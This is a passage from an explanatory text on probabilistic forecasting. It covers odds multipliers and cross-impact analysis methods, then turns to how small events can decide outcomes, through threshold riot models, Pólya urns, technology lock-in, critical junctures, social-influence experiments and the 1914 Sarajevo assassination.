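An event changes the forecast most at near-even forks, but a planner should not ignore lopsided ones, because the decision may depend more on them. Doubling the odds of a branch with probability 0.02 raises its probability only to 0.039, but if that branch would bankrupt the company, the expected loss from it nearly doubles.

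When several events occur, the planner can multiply their multipliers if each one stays the same after the other events have happened. Two independent pieces of bad news that each halve the odds lower the budget's probability from 0.5 to 0.333 and then to 0.2. But if a newspaper prints the minister's resignation letter and it contains nothing new, its multiplier is 1, and it would be a mistake to count it as more bad news.

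### Carrying the change through the tree

The resignation changes the first fork, so the planner recalculates every path that runs through it. The middle column of figures below shows the results if the later forks stay as they were. The last column shows the results if the resignation also weakens the coalition, halving its odds of lasting the year after a successful vote from 1.5 to 0.75. This lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.43.

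| Path | Before | After the resignation | If it also weakens the coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget passes, coalition lasts the year | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.143 |
| Budget passes, coalition collapses | 0.20 | 0.133 | 0.190 |
| Budget fails, early election | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Budget fails, caretaker government | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The probability of each path through a passed budget falls by a third, and the probability of each path through a failed budget rises by a third. A lasting coalition was the most probable of the four paths, but an early election and a caretaker government are now both more probable.

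The company wanted to know whether the coalition would still be in office at the end of the year. The probability that it won't be has risen from 0.70 to 0.80, a smaller change than the one at the budget vote, because the coalition might have collapsed even with a budget. An event can greatly change the probabilities at one fork but only modestly change the probability of the end state the planner cares about. It can also change the probabilities at several forks, as in the last column, and a planner who adjusts only the most obvious one will underestimate the event's effect.

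### Events the forecast already includes

If people had thought a resignation possible, the original 0.5 already allowed for it. In the 300 imagined futures the minister resigns in 60, which is a probability of 0.2. In the other 240 futures the budget passes 130 times, or 54.2 percent. The forecast is the average of the two cases, weighted by their probabilities:

0.2 × 0.333 + 0.8 × 0.542 = 0.5

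The forecast falls by 0.167 if the minister resigns and rises by 0.042 if the minister is still in office when the vote arrives. The rise is smaller but four times as likely, so the two changes cancel out on average. A planner who lowers the forecast after a resignation but doesn't raise it when the minister stays will be too pessimistic on average. How much a planner expects to learn by watching for an event, called its value of information, depends on the size of both changes and how likely each is.

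An event that everyone expects cannot change a forecast much when it happens. Suppose the resignation had been 90 percent likely and the forecast was still 0.5. The forecast could not fall to 0.333, because the budget would need a probability of 2 in the remaining tenth of futures to keep the average at 0.5. Even if the budget were certain to pass with the minister in place, the forecast after a resignation would be (0.5 − 0.1)/0.9, or 0.444. Gordon gives the general limits. The probability of A given B must be at least the larger of zero and (P(A) − 1 + P(B))/P(B), and at most the smaller of one and P(A)/P(B).

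It therefore matters what the planner meant by 0.5. Gordon describes some forecasters who judge each event as though none of the other events had happened, and some who judge it with all the other events in mind. If 0.5 meant "assuming the minister stays", the forecast before anyone knows whether the minister will resign should have been 0.2 × 0.333 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.467. Planners who mix the two practices count the same risk twice or not at all.

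### Causing a branch and revealing it

The arithmetic so far does not depend on why resignations and failed budgets go together. The resignation may cause the budget to fail, because the minister takes a dozen votes into opposition. Or the minister may have counted the votes, seen that the budget would fail and left to avoid the blame, in which case the resignation is only evidence of the coming failure. In both cases, a forecaster who hears the news should move from 0.5 to 0.333.

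One event can make another more likely without causing it. Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, give the example of a building with a heat alarm and a smoke alarm. A fire sets off both, so when one sounds, the other is more likely to sound too, though neither sets off the other. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021), in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, point out that even when event B comes before event A and makes it more likely, some event in between may be the better explanation.

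The distinction matters if the company can intervene, for example by persuading the minister to stay. If resignations cause budgets to fail, the budget becomes as likely to pass in the 60 futures where the minister would have left as in the other 240, and its overall probability rises to 0.542. If a resignation is only a sign that the budget is already in trouble, the budget still passes in just 20 of those 60 futures, and its overall probability stays at 0.5. In that case, the intervention doesn't help the budget and removes a warning sign. The company may see the minister still in office and raise its forecast to 0.542, when the chance is still 0.5.

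The opposite mistake is to treat a cause as a mere sign and let it happen when it could have been stopped. One can test for this by imagining the event happening for an unrelated reason. If the budget would be in as much trouble had the minister left because of illness, the resignation itself does the damage. If not, the trouble comes from whatever usually drives ministers to resign. Often both contribute, and preventing the event then has a smaller effect than one would expect from the odds multiplier.

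### Cross-impact analysis

A planner with one resignation to consider can do this arithmetic by hand, but when twenty events all affect one another, a change in one spreads to the others and back again. Cross-impact analysis, which Gordon and Helmer began in 1966 with their card game, tracks these effects. Players could intervene by "investing" in an event to make it more likely. Gordon notes that the best investment might be in a secondary event that made the one the player wanted more likely. In 1968 Gordon and Hayward programmed the method on a computer at the University of California, Los Angeles.

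An analysis starts with a list of events, usually 10 to 40, from published sources and interviews. Experts estimate the initial probability of each event by some future year. Then, for every pair of events, they estimate the new probability of the second if the first occurs, and enter the results in a matrix. The program converts these estimates into odds multipliers. It also calculates a second multiplier for when the event does not occur, using the same averaging rule that gave 0.542 for the budget.

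The matrix below extends the budget example with a general strike. The top row of figures gives the initial probabilities, judged with the other events in mind.

| If this event occurs | Strike | Resignation | Budget passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (initial probability) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Strike | – | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Resignation | 0.50 | – | 0.33 |
| Budget passes | 0.20 | 0.13 | – |

In each run, the computer takes the events in random order and uses a random number between 0 and 1 to decide whether each one happens. Suppose the strike comes first and the number is 0.15, which is below 0.25, so the strike happens. The odds of a resignation rise from 0.25 to 0.67, a probability of 0.40, and the budget's odds fall from 1 to 0.67, also a probability of 0.40. The resignation comes next, and the number is 0.31, which is below 0.40, so the minister resigns. This halves the budget's odds to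 0.33, a probability of 0.25. The last number, 0.62, is above 0.25, so the budget fails. The run has produced one scenario, in which a strike and a resignation precede a failed budget. The computer resets the probabilities, repeats the process many times, and counts how often each event occurs.

For this matrix, the long-run frequencies almost exactly match the initial probabilities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.50. This should happen if the experts had the other events in mind and their answers are consistent with one another. If they judged each event in isolation, the frequencies can differ a good deal from the initial probabilities, and the frequencies become the new forecast.

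The planner then changes the matrix and runs it again. A sensitivity test changes a doubtful estimate to see whether it matters enough to deserve more work. A policy test changes an initial probability or adds an event. If we make the strike certain and decide it first in every run, the budget passes about 38 percent of the time, slightly less than the 40 percent in the matrix. The judged effect of a strike on the budget already includes the effect of the extra resignations it causes. The run then counts part of that effect again, which produces the gap.

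Deciding events in random order causes a larger distortion. In a worked example about the chemical industry, Gordon supposes that more government intervention would raise the probability of declining returns on conventional research from 0.20 to 0.40. When the program makes intervention certain, the final probability is only 0.29. Likewise, the probability of computer-based research was supposed to rise from 0.25 to 0.35 but reaches only 0.30. About half of the judged effect is lost in both cases, probably because in half the runs the program decides whether the affected event occurs before it reaches the intervention. To estimate the effects of an event, an analyst should therefore have the program decide that event first.

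### Why the method uses odds

The first program did not use odds. Schindler (1979), in *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes its rule, which amounts to

*p*′ = *p* + *s* × *p*(1 − *p*)

where *s* runs from −1 to 1 and expresses the direction, strength and timing of the effect. This is the small-effect formula from earlier with *s* in place of ln *m*, applied to effects of every size. It can never push a probability above 1 or below 0, but it also caps the change at 0.25. Selwyn Enzer, who also worked on the method, objected that no event could have a large effect on something initially very unlikely. Under this rule, even the strongest influence raises a probability of 0.20 only to 0.36, while an odds multiplier of 20 raises it to 0.83.

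The first program also left the probabilities unchanged when an event did not occur. In the budget example, the forecast would fall after a resignation but never rise without one, which lowers the average to 0.467. Enzer's revised method adjusted for events that did not occur, and it replaced the old rule with what he called a constant change of odds, in which one event multiplies another's odds by the same factor whatever has happened before. This makes the calculation manageable, but it is a strong assumption, because a strike might hurt a budget badly under a weak finance minister and hardly at all under a strong one.

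### Judgements that cannot all be true

Experts who answer dozens of questions about pairs of events usually contradict themselves. Gordon's limits expose some of these contradictions. If one event has an initial probability of 0.50 and another has 0.60, the probability of the first given the second must lie between 0.17 and 0.83. An expert who answers zero has misjudged either this conditional probability or one of the initial ones.

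Gordon sees a benefit in making the experts decide which answer to change, because they learn from it. The workload is harder to defend, since forty events require 1,560 conditional judgements, and Gordon remarks that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". He also concedes that nobody has proved that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than unconditional ones.

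Estimates can pass Gordon's test for every pair of events and still be inconsistent as a whole. Suppose three events each have a probability of 0.5, and the experts say that no two of them can happen together. Every pair passes the test. But the probabilities of events that exclude one another cannot add up to more than 1, and these add up to 1.5, so no set of probabilities for the possible futures fits all the experts' answers.

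Schindler reports a more basic problem, raised by Mitchell and Tydeman, who found that respondents were often unsure what the question meant. Many took "if A occurs" to mean "if A occurs first". A true conditional probability covers all the futures in which both events happen, in either order, and once the initial probabilities are known, half of the matrix determines the other half. But a judgement about how A would affect B doesn't determine how B would affect A, so applying the consistency test to causal answers can "correct" sensible judgements. Mitchell and Tydeman's remedy was to ask explicitly about order and calculate the conditional probabilities from the replies.

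### Turoff's log-odds version

In 1972 Murray Turoff proposed a version that works directly with log-odds. The log-odds of each event equal a constant plus a sum of influences, one for each other event, and each influence is a fixed factor times the other event's probability. For the budget and the resignation alone, the equation that reproduces the planner's judgements is

ln(odds the budget passes) = 0.173 − 0.866 × P(resignation)

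When the resignation has its initial probability of 0.2, the right-hand side is zero and the budget's probability is 0.5. If the resignation is certain, the right-hand side is −0.693 and the budget's probability is 0.333. If the resignation is ruled out, the right-hand side is 0.173 and the budget's probability is 0.543, very close to the 0.542 that we found by averaging. The equation therefore treats the resignation as an anticipated event, and a rumour that raises its probability to 0.6 already lowers the budget's probability to 0.41.

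As Turoff and Bañuls explain in *Major Extensions to Cross-Impact Analysis*, log-odds put influences on a scale where they can be added and subtracted, with zero at a probability of 0.5. The constant stands for the influence of all unlisted events. In their example model of software projects, which has 18 events, these constants account for 9 percent of the total influence. Because Turoff made all the estimates himself, that figure shows only how complete he believed the list to be.

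Turoff also replaced the random runs with a procedure that produces a single scenario. It finds the event whose probability is closest to 0 or 1, rounds that probability to the nearer of the two, recalculates the others, and repeats until no events are left. Schindler doubted that this scenario deserved special status, because the most probable event may not happen first, or at all, and crisis planners worry about surprises.

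The choice of procedure can change the conclusions. In *Cross-impact analysis experimentation using two techniques to revise marginal probabilities*, Mphahlele, Olugbara and colleagues (2011) applied both random runs and Turoff's procedure to two matrices from earlier publications. They ranked the events by expected impact, a score that combines the size of an event's cross-impacts with the probabilities involved. For a matrix of three events, both procedures gave the same ranking as the experts' original probabilities.

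For ten events, the random runs and Turoff's procedure gave different results. The ranking from the random runs had a correlation of 0.92 with the original ranking, where 1 means an identical order. The ranking from Turoff's procedure had a correlation of −0.19, so it had almost no relation to the original. One event that the experts had given a probability of 0.80 came out at 0.72 in the random runs and 0.13 in Turoff's procedure.

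Mphahlele and colleagues do not conclude that either procedure is better, and a result's closeness to the experts' first guesses is not evidence of accuracy. The results probably differ partly because the procedures measure different things. Random runs average over many possible futures, while Turoff's procedure records each event's probability after treating the earlier events as settled, so the later probabilities are conditional on one particular path. A planner who wants to know which events matter across many futures should not take the ranking from a single path. Even so, a ranking that changes this much with the method of calculation is weak grounds for spending money on the top event.

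### Cross-impact balances

Cross-impact balance analysis, which Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, avoids the problems with probabilities by using scores instead. Each uncertain factor has a few possible outcomes, and experts score how strongly each outcome promotes or hinders every outcome of the other factors, from −3 to 3. To test a scenario, the analyst adds up the scores that each possible outcome of a factor receives from the scenario's outcomes for the other factors. The scenario is consistent if no factor has an alternative with a higher total than the outcome in the scenario. In the budget example, a minister who stays and a passed budget favour each other, as do a resignation and a failed budget, so only these two combinations are consistent.

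Salo and colleagues object that the test rejects too many scenarios. In one of Weimer-Jehle's own examples, only 3 of 324 scenarios pass, and they construct matrices for which none pass. Suppose a minister who stays gets the budget through, but a passed budget lets the minister retire. Without the minister the budget fails, and a failed budget makes the minister stay and try again. All four combinations fail the test, even though one of them has to happen.

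A yes-or-no test also hides how close a fork was, because it rules out a scenario whether its total falls short by one point or by six. This matters most in risk assessment, where the danger may lie in an unlikely combination. Analysts can add such scenarios by hand, as Salo and colleagues acknowledge, but the method gives them no way to tell whether they have added enough. Salo and colleagues had a reason to dwell on the faults, since they were proposing a rival method. Still, Roponen and Salo, who co-wrote that paper, describe methods without probabilities as easy to use and well suited to exploration.

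### From pairwise judgements to a probability for every scenario

Salo and colleagues ask how many times as likely one outcome becomes when another is known to occur. This multiplier applies to the probability, whereas Gordon's applies to the odds. A resignation lowers the budget's probability from 0.5 to 0.333, a factor of two thirds, and a passed budget lowers the probability of a resignation from 0.2 to 0.133, also a factor of two thirds. The factor is always the same in both directions, which halves the number of questions. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, an event with probability 0.9 can become at most 1.11 times as likely, while an odds multiplier has no upper limit.

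Before each new answer, their software calculates the range of values that would fit the earlier ones, to prevent contradictions. Roponen and Salo found that this becomes hard to compute when there are many factors, and they instead accept contradictory answers and find the set of probabilities that fits them best. In their example, an invented island chooses between nuclear power and renewables. The estimates look reasonable, but the probabilities of all the nuclear and renewable combinations add up to 1.014 instead of 1.

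The program starts with one factor and adds the others one at a time. At each step it chooses conditional probabilities as close as possible to the experts' multipliers while keeping each outcome's initial probability exactly as stated. Experts can declare that knowing one factor wouldn't change the probabilities of another once the remaining factors are known, and the program then leaves out the link between those two. This produces a joint distribution, which gives a probability for every possible combination of outcomes. Analysts can store it as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect related factors and each factor has a table of probabilities conditional on the factors that point to it.

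Roponen and Salo used the method to study how 3D printing might affect the Finnish Defence Forces by 2035. In a four-hour online workshop, experts settled on 11 factors, such as printing costs, regulation and the importance of printed spare parts, with three outcomes each. These give 177,147 scenarios, and a laptop calculated all their probabilities in 3.9 seconds.

The experts gave a probability of 0.7 that printed spare parts would be of low importance in peacetime, and 0.45 that they would be in a crisis. If the two outcomes were independent, the probability of both would be about 0.32. In the joint distribution it is 0.41, because the same developments affect both. When the analysts fixed the seven factors outside the military's control at their most likely combination, printed parts were very likely to matter in a crisis. When they fixed the same factors at a more pessimistic combination,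 in which the technology and the industry advance slowly, printed parts were unlikely to matter at all. The first combination has a probability of only 8.6 percent, and the second 2.3 percent.

These figures are less exact than they look, because many joint distributions of the eleven factors fit the experts' judgements about pairs equally well. The program starts its search from equal values and tends to finish near an even spread, which Roponen and Salo think is appropriate when the experts have said nothing to the contrary. In tests on invented data, changing the order in which the program added the factors made little difference. Those tests show that the calculation is stable, but they did not check whether the experts were right about 2035.

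Fixing a factor in such a network also shows only what to expect on learning that outcome, not the effect of bringing it about, because the multipliers can reflect signs as well as causes. In the Finnish results, printed spare parts have practically no chance of becoming important if the forces have hardly any digital model files to print from. Roponen and Salo advise the military to start collecting files early if it wants to pursue the idea. The advice is sensible because a printer needs a file, a fact the multipliers do not contain.

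## When a small event can decide the outcome

So far the planner has judged how strongly an event affects a fork, such as judging that a resignation halves the odds of a budget passing. Most small events have small effects. If one commuter stays at home, a city's traffic hardly changes. A small event has a large odds multiplier only when something amplifies it. Other people may join in because they saw someone start, an early lead may attract more support, or the system may be so unstable that a small push determines its direction. Simple models of these processes let us calculate when a single event matters.

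### Thresholds in a crowd

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

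If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the original crowd as radicals and the changed one as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

The size of the riot also depends on where the gap is. If the person with threshold 60 had a threshold of 61 instead, the riot would stop at 60 people. In general, the share of the crowd rioting at one moment equals the share whose thresholds were at or below the number rioting the moment before. The riot stops growing when the share rioting is the same from one moment to the next.

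More realistic crowds can also be sensitive to small changes. Suppose the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If they cluster closely around the average, few people are willing to riot early, and the riot stalls. As the spread widens, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about 6, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation reaches about 12.2. At that point there are just enough people with low thresholds to carry the riot past where it used to stall.

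Chance can also decide who turns up. If a crowd of 100 gathers at random from a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common, the probability that nobody in it has threshold 0 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The probability that exactly one person has threshold 0 and nobody has threshold 1 is about 0.14. So about half of these crowds produce no rioters or just one, and a city can have a riot one night and none the next without any change in its people's attitudes. If each gathering has a 10 percent chance of becoming a large riot, a city with ten gatherings has a 65 percent chance of at least one.

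A small change stops this riot much more easily than it starts one. In simulations for the same paper, people gave extra weight to what their friends were doing. Almost any pattern of friendships broke up the riot of 100, usually leaving one rioter. The crowd that had stopped at one rioter rarely grew beyond five or ten rioters.

Granovetter assumed that people follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let people occasionally join too early, hold back, or drop out by mistake, with an average error rate of 3 percent. They simulated 100 crowds of 100 people at Granovetter's critical point, where the average threshold is 25 and the standard deviation 12.2. With exact thresholds, a quarter of the crowds reached almost full participation and the rest fizzled out. With mistakes, all of them reached full participation within about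 25 rounds, because someone eventually joined by mistake and the crowd became large enough to meet the next person's threshold.

This result seriously challenges the idea that one missing person decides what a large crowd does, but it depends on the crowd's size and on time. Groups of ten remained unpredictable even after 100 rounds because they had fewer chances for a helpful mistake. Mistakes also made some crowds less predictable, by sometimes starting a riot where there were too few instigators for one to start under exact thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko suggest that this could help explain surprises such as the Arab Spring, though their evidence comes from simulations, not records of real uprisings.

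### Early leads that grow

An early event can matter because people react to how many others have joined, as in a crowd, or because each success makes the next one more likely. The standard model of the second case is an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls approaches a limit that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so red has a probability of 1/2 of a lasting majority.

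Adding one extra red ball at the start raises this probability to 3/4. An urn with two red balls and one blue is the same as the original urn after a first draw of red, so we can calculate the probability by considering 200 original urns. Red is drawn first in 100 of them. Red also ends with a majority in 100, and its final share in those urns averages 3/4, since it is equally likely to be anywhere between 1/2 and 1. In this model, the chance that the first draw was red equals the final share of red, so red was drawn first in 75 of the urns where it ends with a majority. This means that 75 of the 100 urns where red was drawn first end with a red majority.

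The same extra ball has less effect later on:

| Balls of each colour when one red ball is added | Probability of a lasting red majority | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 0.54 | 1.2 |

A later event must be bigger to have as large an effect as one ball at the start. With six balls of each colour, two extra red balls raise the probability to 0.71 and three raise it to 0.79.

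The economist Brian Arthur studied a similar process in markets, first in a working paper and then in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, and each is equally likely to prefer A or B. Each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of track gauge, which is more useful to a railway when more of its connecting railways use the same one.

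Suppose buyers choose in turn between technologies A and B. A buyer's own preference is worth 9.5 points, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 point to its value. As long as neither technology is 10 adopters ahead, each buyer follows their own preference, so A's lead goes up or down by one at random. Once A is 10 ahead, even buyers who prefer B choose A, since 10 points outweigh 9.5. From then on everyone chooses A, which Arthur calls lock-in.

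The lead is therefore a random walk between two barriers, as the web page *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes it. A's probability of winning rises in equal steps from 0 at B's barrier to 1 at A's. It is 0.5 when neither technology leads, and each buyer changes it by 0.05. If one buyer had preferred B instead of A, A's lead would be smaller by two and its probability of winning would be 0.10 lower. Lock-in takes 100 buyers on average.

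Unlike a ball in the urn, a buyer in this model has the same effect at any point before lock-in and none afterward. Stronger personal preferences make each buyer's effect smaller. If a buyer's own preference were worth 99.5 points, the barriers would be at a lead of 100, and each buyer would move the probability by only 0.005.

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, defines small events as those outside an observer's knowledge. In his model, the observer knows everything except the order in which buyers arrive. Someone who knew that order could predict which technology would win, so whether an event counts as small depends as much on what the forecaster knows as on the event itself.

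Small events matter here because technologies with increasing returns become more attractive as they spread. Others become less attractive, as hydroelectric power does when the best dam sites run out. Buyers then switch to whichever technology is behind, and in Arthur's model the market ends up evenly split regardless of the order in which buyers arrive. Even with increasing returns, two technologies can share a market if the benefits of wider adoption run out early enough. Once a market locks in, small subsidies for the losing technology have no effect, though a very large one could drive out the winner.

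Arthur's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which he described as inefficient for modern typing but too widespread to replace. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that there was only weak evidence that the rival Dvorak keyboard was better. Arthur's model shows that luck can lock a market into a worse product, but showing that this has happened in a given market requires evidence about the products.

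### A weak push at an unstable point

If someone presses down lightly on an upright thin ruler, it stays straight and springs back after a sideways tap. Beyond a certain pressure, it bends to the left or the right. Mathematicians call this point a bifurcation. Near it, a very light tap can determine which way the ruler bends, but reversing the bend takes a much harder push.

A real ruler also gets random knocks from a shaky hand or a draught, and these can outweigh a tap. Suppose the ruler receives 100 knocks of equal strength before it bends, each equally likely to push it left or right. They partly cancel, typically leaving a net push of about 10 knocks in one direction, because the typical net push grows with the square root of the number of knocks. If the ruler bends in the direction of the net push, one extra knock to the right raises the chance of bending right from 0.50 to only 0.54.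 A push ten times as strong as that knock raises it to 0.84.

A weak but constant bias can do as much as that strong push. If the surface slopes slightly, adding a tenth of a knock to the right each time, the bias also adds up to 10 after 100 knocks, and the ruler bends right with probability 0.84. After 400 knocks the bias adds up to 40 while the random total is typically 20, and the probability is 0.98. For a bias *g* per knock, random knocks of size *σ* and *n* knocks in all, the probability is approximately

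P(right) = Φ(*g*√*n* / *σ*)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a bell-curve variable with average 0 and standard deviation 1 is below *z*. This simple version counts all knocks equally, whereas a real unstable system magnifies the earlier ones. But the same comparison applies, and a slower passage through the unstable period gives a weak, steady bias more time to overcome the noise.

In *Weak Neutral Currents and the Origin of Biomolecular Chirality* (1985), the chemists Dilip Kondepudi and George Nelson applied this reasoning to why living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids. They argued that a minute energy difference between the left-handed and right-handed forms could have determined which one prevailed, if the chemistry passed through its bifurcation slowly enough. Their explanation remains one of several hypotheses.

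In this model, the pressure makes the ruler bend, and the knocks determine only which way. A planner should therefore ask whether an event can prevent a change or only determine its direction. This distinction matters in the dispute over 1914.

### Critical junctures

Political scientists who study how institutions develop call such periods critical junctures. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define them as relatively short periods with a "substantially heightened probability" that people's choices will affect the outcome of interest. "Short" is relative to the process that follows, so a decade might count as a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for one a year later.

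A critical juncture is specific to an institution, so an upheaval that leaves a country's party system open to change may leave its courts or welfare state untouched. A critical juncture also need not end in change. If leaders considered replacing a democracy with a dictatorship and could have done so, but decided against it, the period was still a critical juncture. Capoccia and Kelemen warn that researchers who study only cases that ended in change will misjudge which decisions mattered.

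They also distinguish a critical juncture from a tipping point, where a cause that has been building for a long time crosses a threshold. Actions just before the tipping point might have delayed it. But if the probability of the outcome has been rising steadily for years, no brief period stands out as the one in which choices mattered most.

Capoccia and Kelemen doubt that models of small random events suit politics. Arthur's paper opens with an imaginary island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Chance events, such as a dog running into the road, might lead slightly more drivers to one side, and others would then follow. But according to Capoccia and Kelemen, French officials set a keep-right rule for Paris in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the practice across much of Europe. They accept that accidents can influence decisions, but they expect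 powerful people's decisions to matter more, much as Kahn did with his branching points.

To compare rival claims about which moment was decisive, they propose a score with two parts. The probability jump measures how much more likely the outcome became and how close to certain it was afterwards. Temporal leverage measures how long the effects lasted compared with the juncture itself. One way to combine them is

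criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. If a month of negotiations raises the probability of an outcome five years later from 0.1 to 0.6, the score is about 0.33 × 4.1, or 1.4. If an hour of talks ten hours before the outcome raises its probability from 0.90 to 0.95, the score is about 0.11.

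Using the lowest probability lets the score include near misses. If the chance that a democracy survives drops from 0.9 to 0.4 during a crisis and then returns to 0.9, the score includes the drop of 0.5, which a comparison of before and after would miss.

Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula to clarify what people are arguing about when they say that one moment mattered more than another. They don't expect historians to calculate scores with it. The formula can't settle these arguments, because its probabilities are matters of judgement. It also measures a whole juncture, during which many things happen, so it can't isolate the effect of one event.

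Comparing similar countries that made different choices may show what would have happened in one had it chosen differently. But leaders learn from earlier cases, so a government that has watched fascists take power next door may react differently to its own fascists.

### Experiments with parallel worlds

In an experiment, researchers can run the same process several times. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. They assigned some visitors at random to a group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the worlds started with the same songs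 and no downloads, and none could affect another.

The researchers ran this design twice. In the first experiment, each visitor saw the songs in a random arrangement. In the second, the website listed them by popularity, which made the choices of earlier visitors more prominent. The researchers used a song's share of downloads in the independent group as a measure of its quality.

Showing download counts made success more unequal and less predictable. A song's market share differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group, and the difference was larger in the second experiment. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others. The song "Lockdown", which Watts later wrote about in the *New York Times* (2007), ranked 26th in the independent group, first in one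 world and 40th in another.

Missing information about the songs or the listeners is unlikely to explain such differences, because random assignment made the groups comparable. The differences came from who happened to arrive early and what those people chose. Social influence was probably weaker in the music market than in real life, where advertising and critics also matter.

Most of the participants were young Americans recruited through a website for teenagers. Salganik and Watts got similar results when they repeated the experiment with 2,930 people, 63 percent of whom were 35 or older (*Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, 2009). *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) reports another experiment, with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers gave the songs false download counts that reversed their popularity ranking. For most songs, the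 false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs eventually recovered, so the misleading start did not determine the whole market.

In the music market, many early choices differed between worlds at once. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested a single event in *Social Influence Bias* (2013). Over five months, they gave a random few thousand of 101,281 new comments on a social news website one initial vote, either up or down, and gave the rest no extra vote. An initial up-vote made the first person to see a comment 32 percent more likely to vote it up and raised its final score by 25 percent on average. The effect was clear for comments about politics, culture and business, but not for every topic.

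An initial down-vote had no such lasting effect. It made further down-votes more likely, but it also drew up-votes from people who seemed to be correcting it. Readers on this website therefore amplified an undeserved up-vote, as in a process with increasing returns, but largely cancelled an undeserved down-vote, as in a process that returns to its previous path.

Later results suggest that the effect depends on the website. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2017), by Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger, reports similar experiments on Reddit. A random up-vote raised the final score of posts by 11 percent on average but had no such effect on comments. A random down-vote lowered the final score of posts by 5 percent and of comments by 37 percent. The asymmetry Muchnik and his colleagues found is therefore not a general rule, and a forecaster can't apply an odds multiplier measured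 on one website to another.

Michael Macy, Sebastian Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion Cascades and the Unpredictability of Partisan Polarization*, used parallel worlds to study political opinions. They asked 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans for their views on issues that did not yet divide the parties. Only in some worlds could participants see which party's supporters had so far tended to agree with a statement.

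When participants could see how others had answered, the parties moved further apart, but a position that Democrats favoured in one world could become the Republican position in another. Early answers linked the position to a party, and later participants answered along party lines. Macy and his colleagues conclude that some real partisan divisions might just as easily have gone the other way. The experiment supports this only for new issues, because a few early opinions could no longer reverse a division with decades of party history.

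### Assassination attempts that succeeded or failed by chance

Nobody can assign wars and revolutions at random, but chance sometimes has a similar effect. In November 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall earlier than planned, thirteen minutes before a bomb exploded there. Whether an assassin's bullet or bomb kills its target often depends on such details, which have little to do with the country's politics.

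In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken used the role of luck in assassination attempts to measure what killing a leader changes. They collected 298 attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004, 59 of which killed the leader, and compared successes with failures among the 251 attempts in which the attacker used the weapon. If luck separates the two groups, later differences between them show the effect of the death rather than of the unrest that led to the attempt.

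A transition to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after a successful assassination attempt on an autocrat than after a failed one. Later changes of leader were also 19 percentage points more likely to follow the country's formal rules. Signs of these effects remained ten years later. Killing a democratic leader made no comparable difference, perhaps because democracies have established rules for replacing a leader, whereas an autocrat's regime may depend on one person.

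The effect on war was weaker. Jones and Olken found little change on average, though a leader's death seemed to intensify small conflicts that were already under way.

These figures are averages across many countries. A rise of 13 points means about 13 more transitions for every 100 autocrats killed, so most of the deaths did not lead to one. The study also does not directly cover the most famous case, the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, because he was heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne and not a national leader.

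### Sarajevo, 1914

On 28 June 1914 a conspirator in Sarajevo threw a bomb that failed to kill Franz Ferdinand and his wife Sophie. Later that day their driver took a wrong turn and stopped near another conspirator, a young Bosnian Serb named Gavrilo Princip, who shot them both. Within six weeks most of the great powers were at war.

Many historians have treated these accidents as unimportant. They argue that the alliances, the arms race and nationalism had been building up for years, so if the murders had not started a war in Europe, something else would have. In terms of the ruler, the pressure had passed the critical point, and it didn't matter which knock came first. International relations scholars have added general theories, for example that wars become likely when a rising power catches up with the dominant one.

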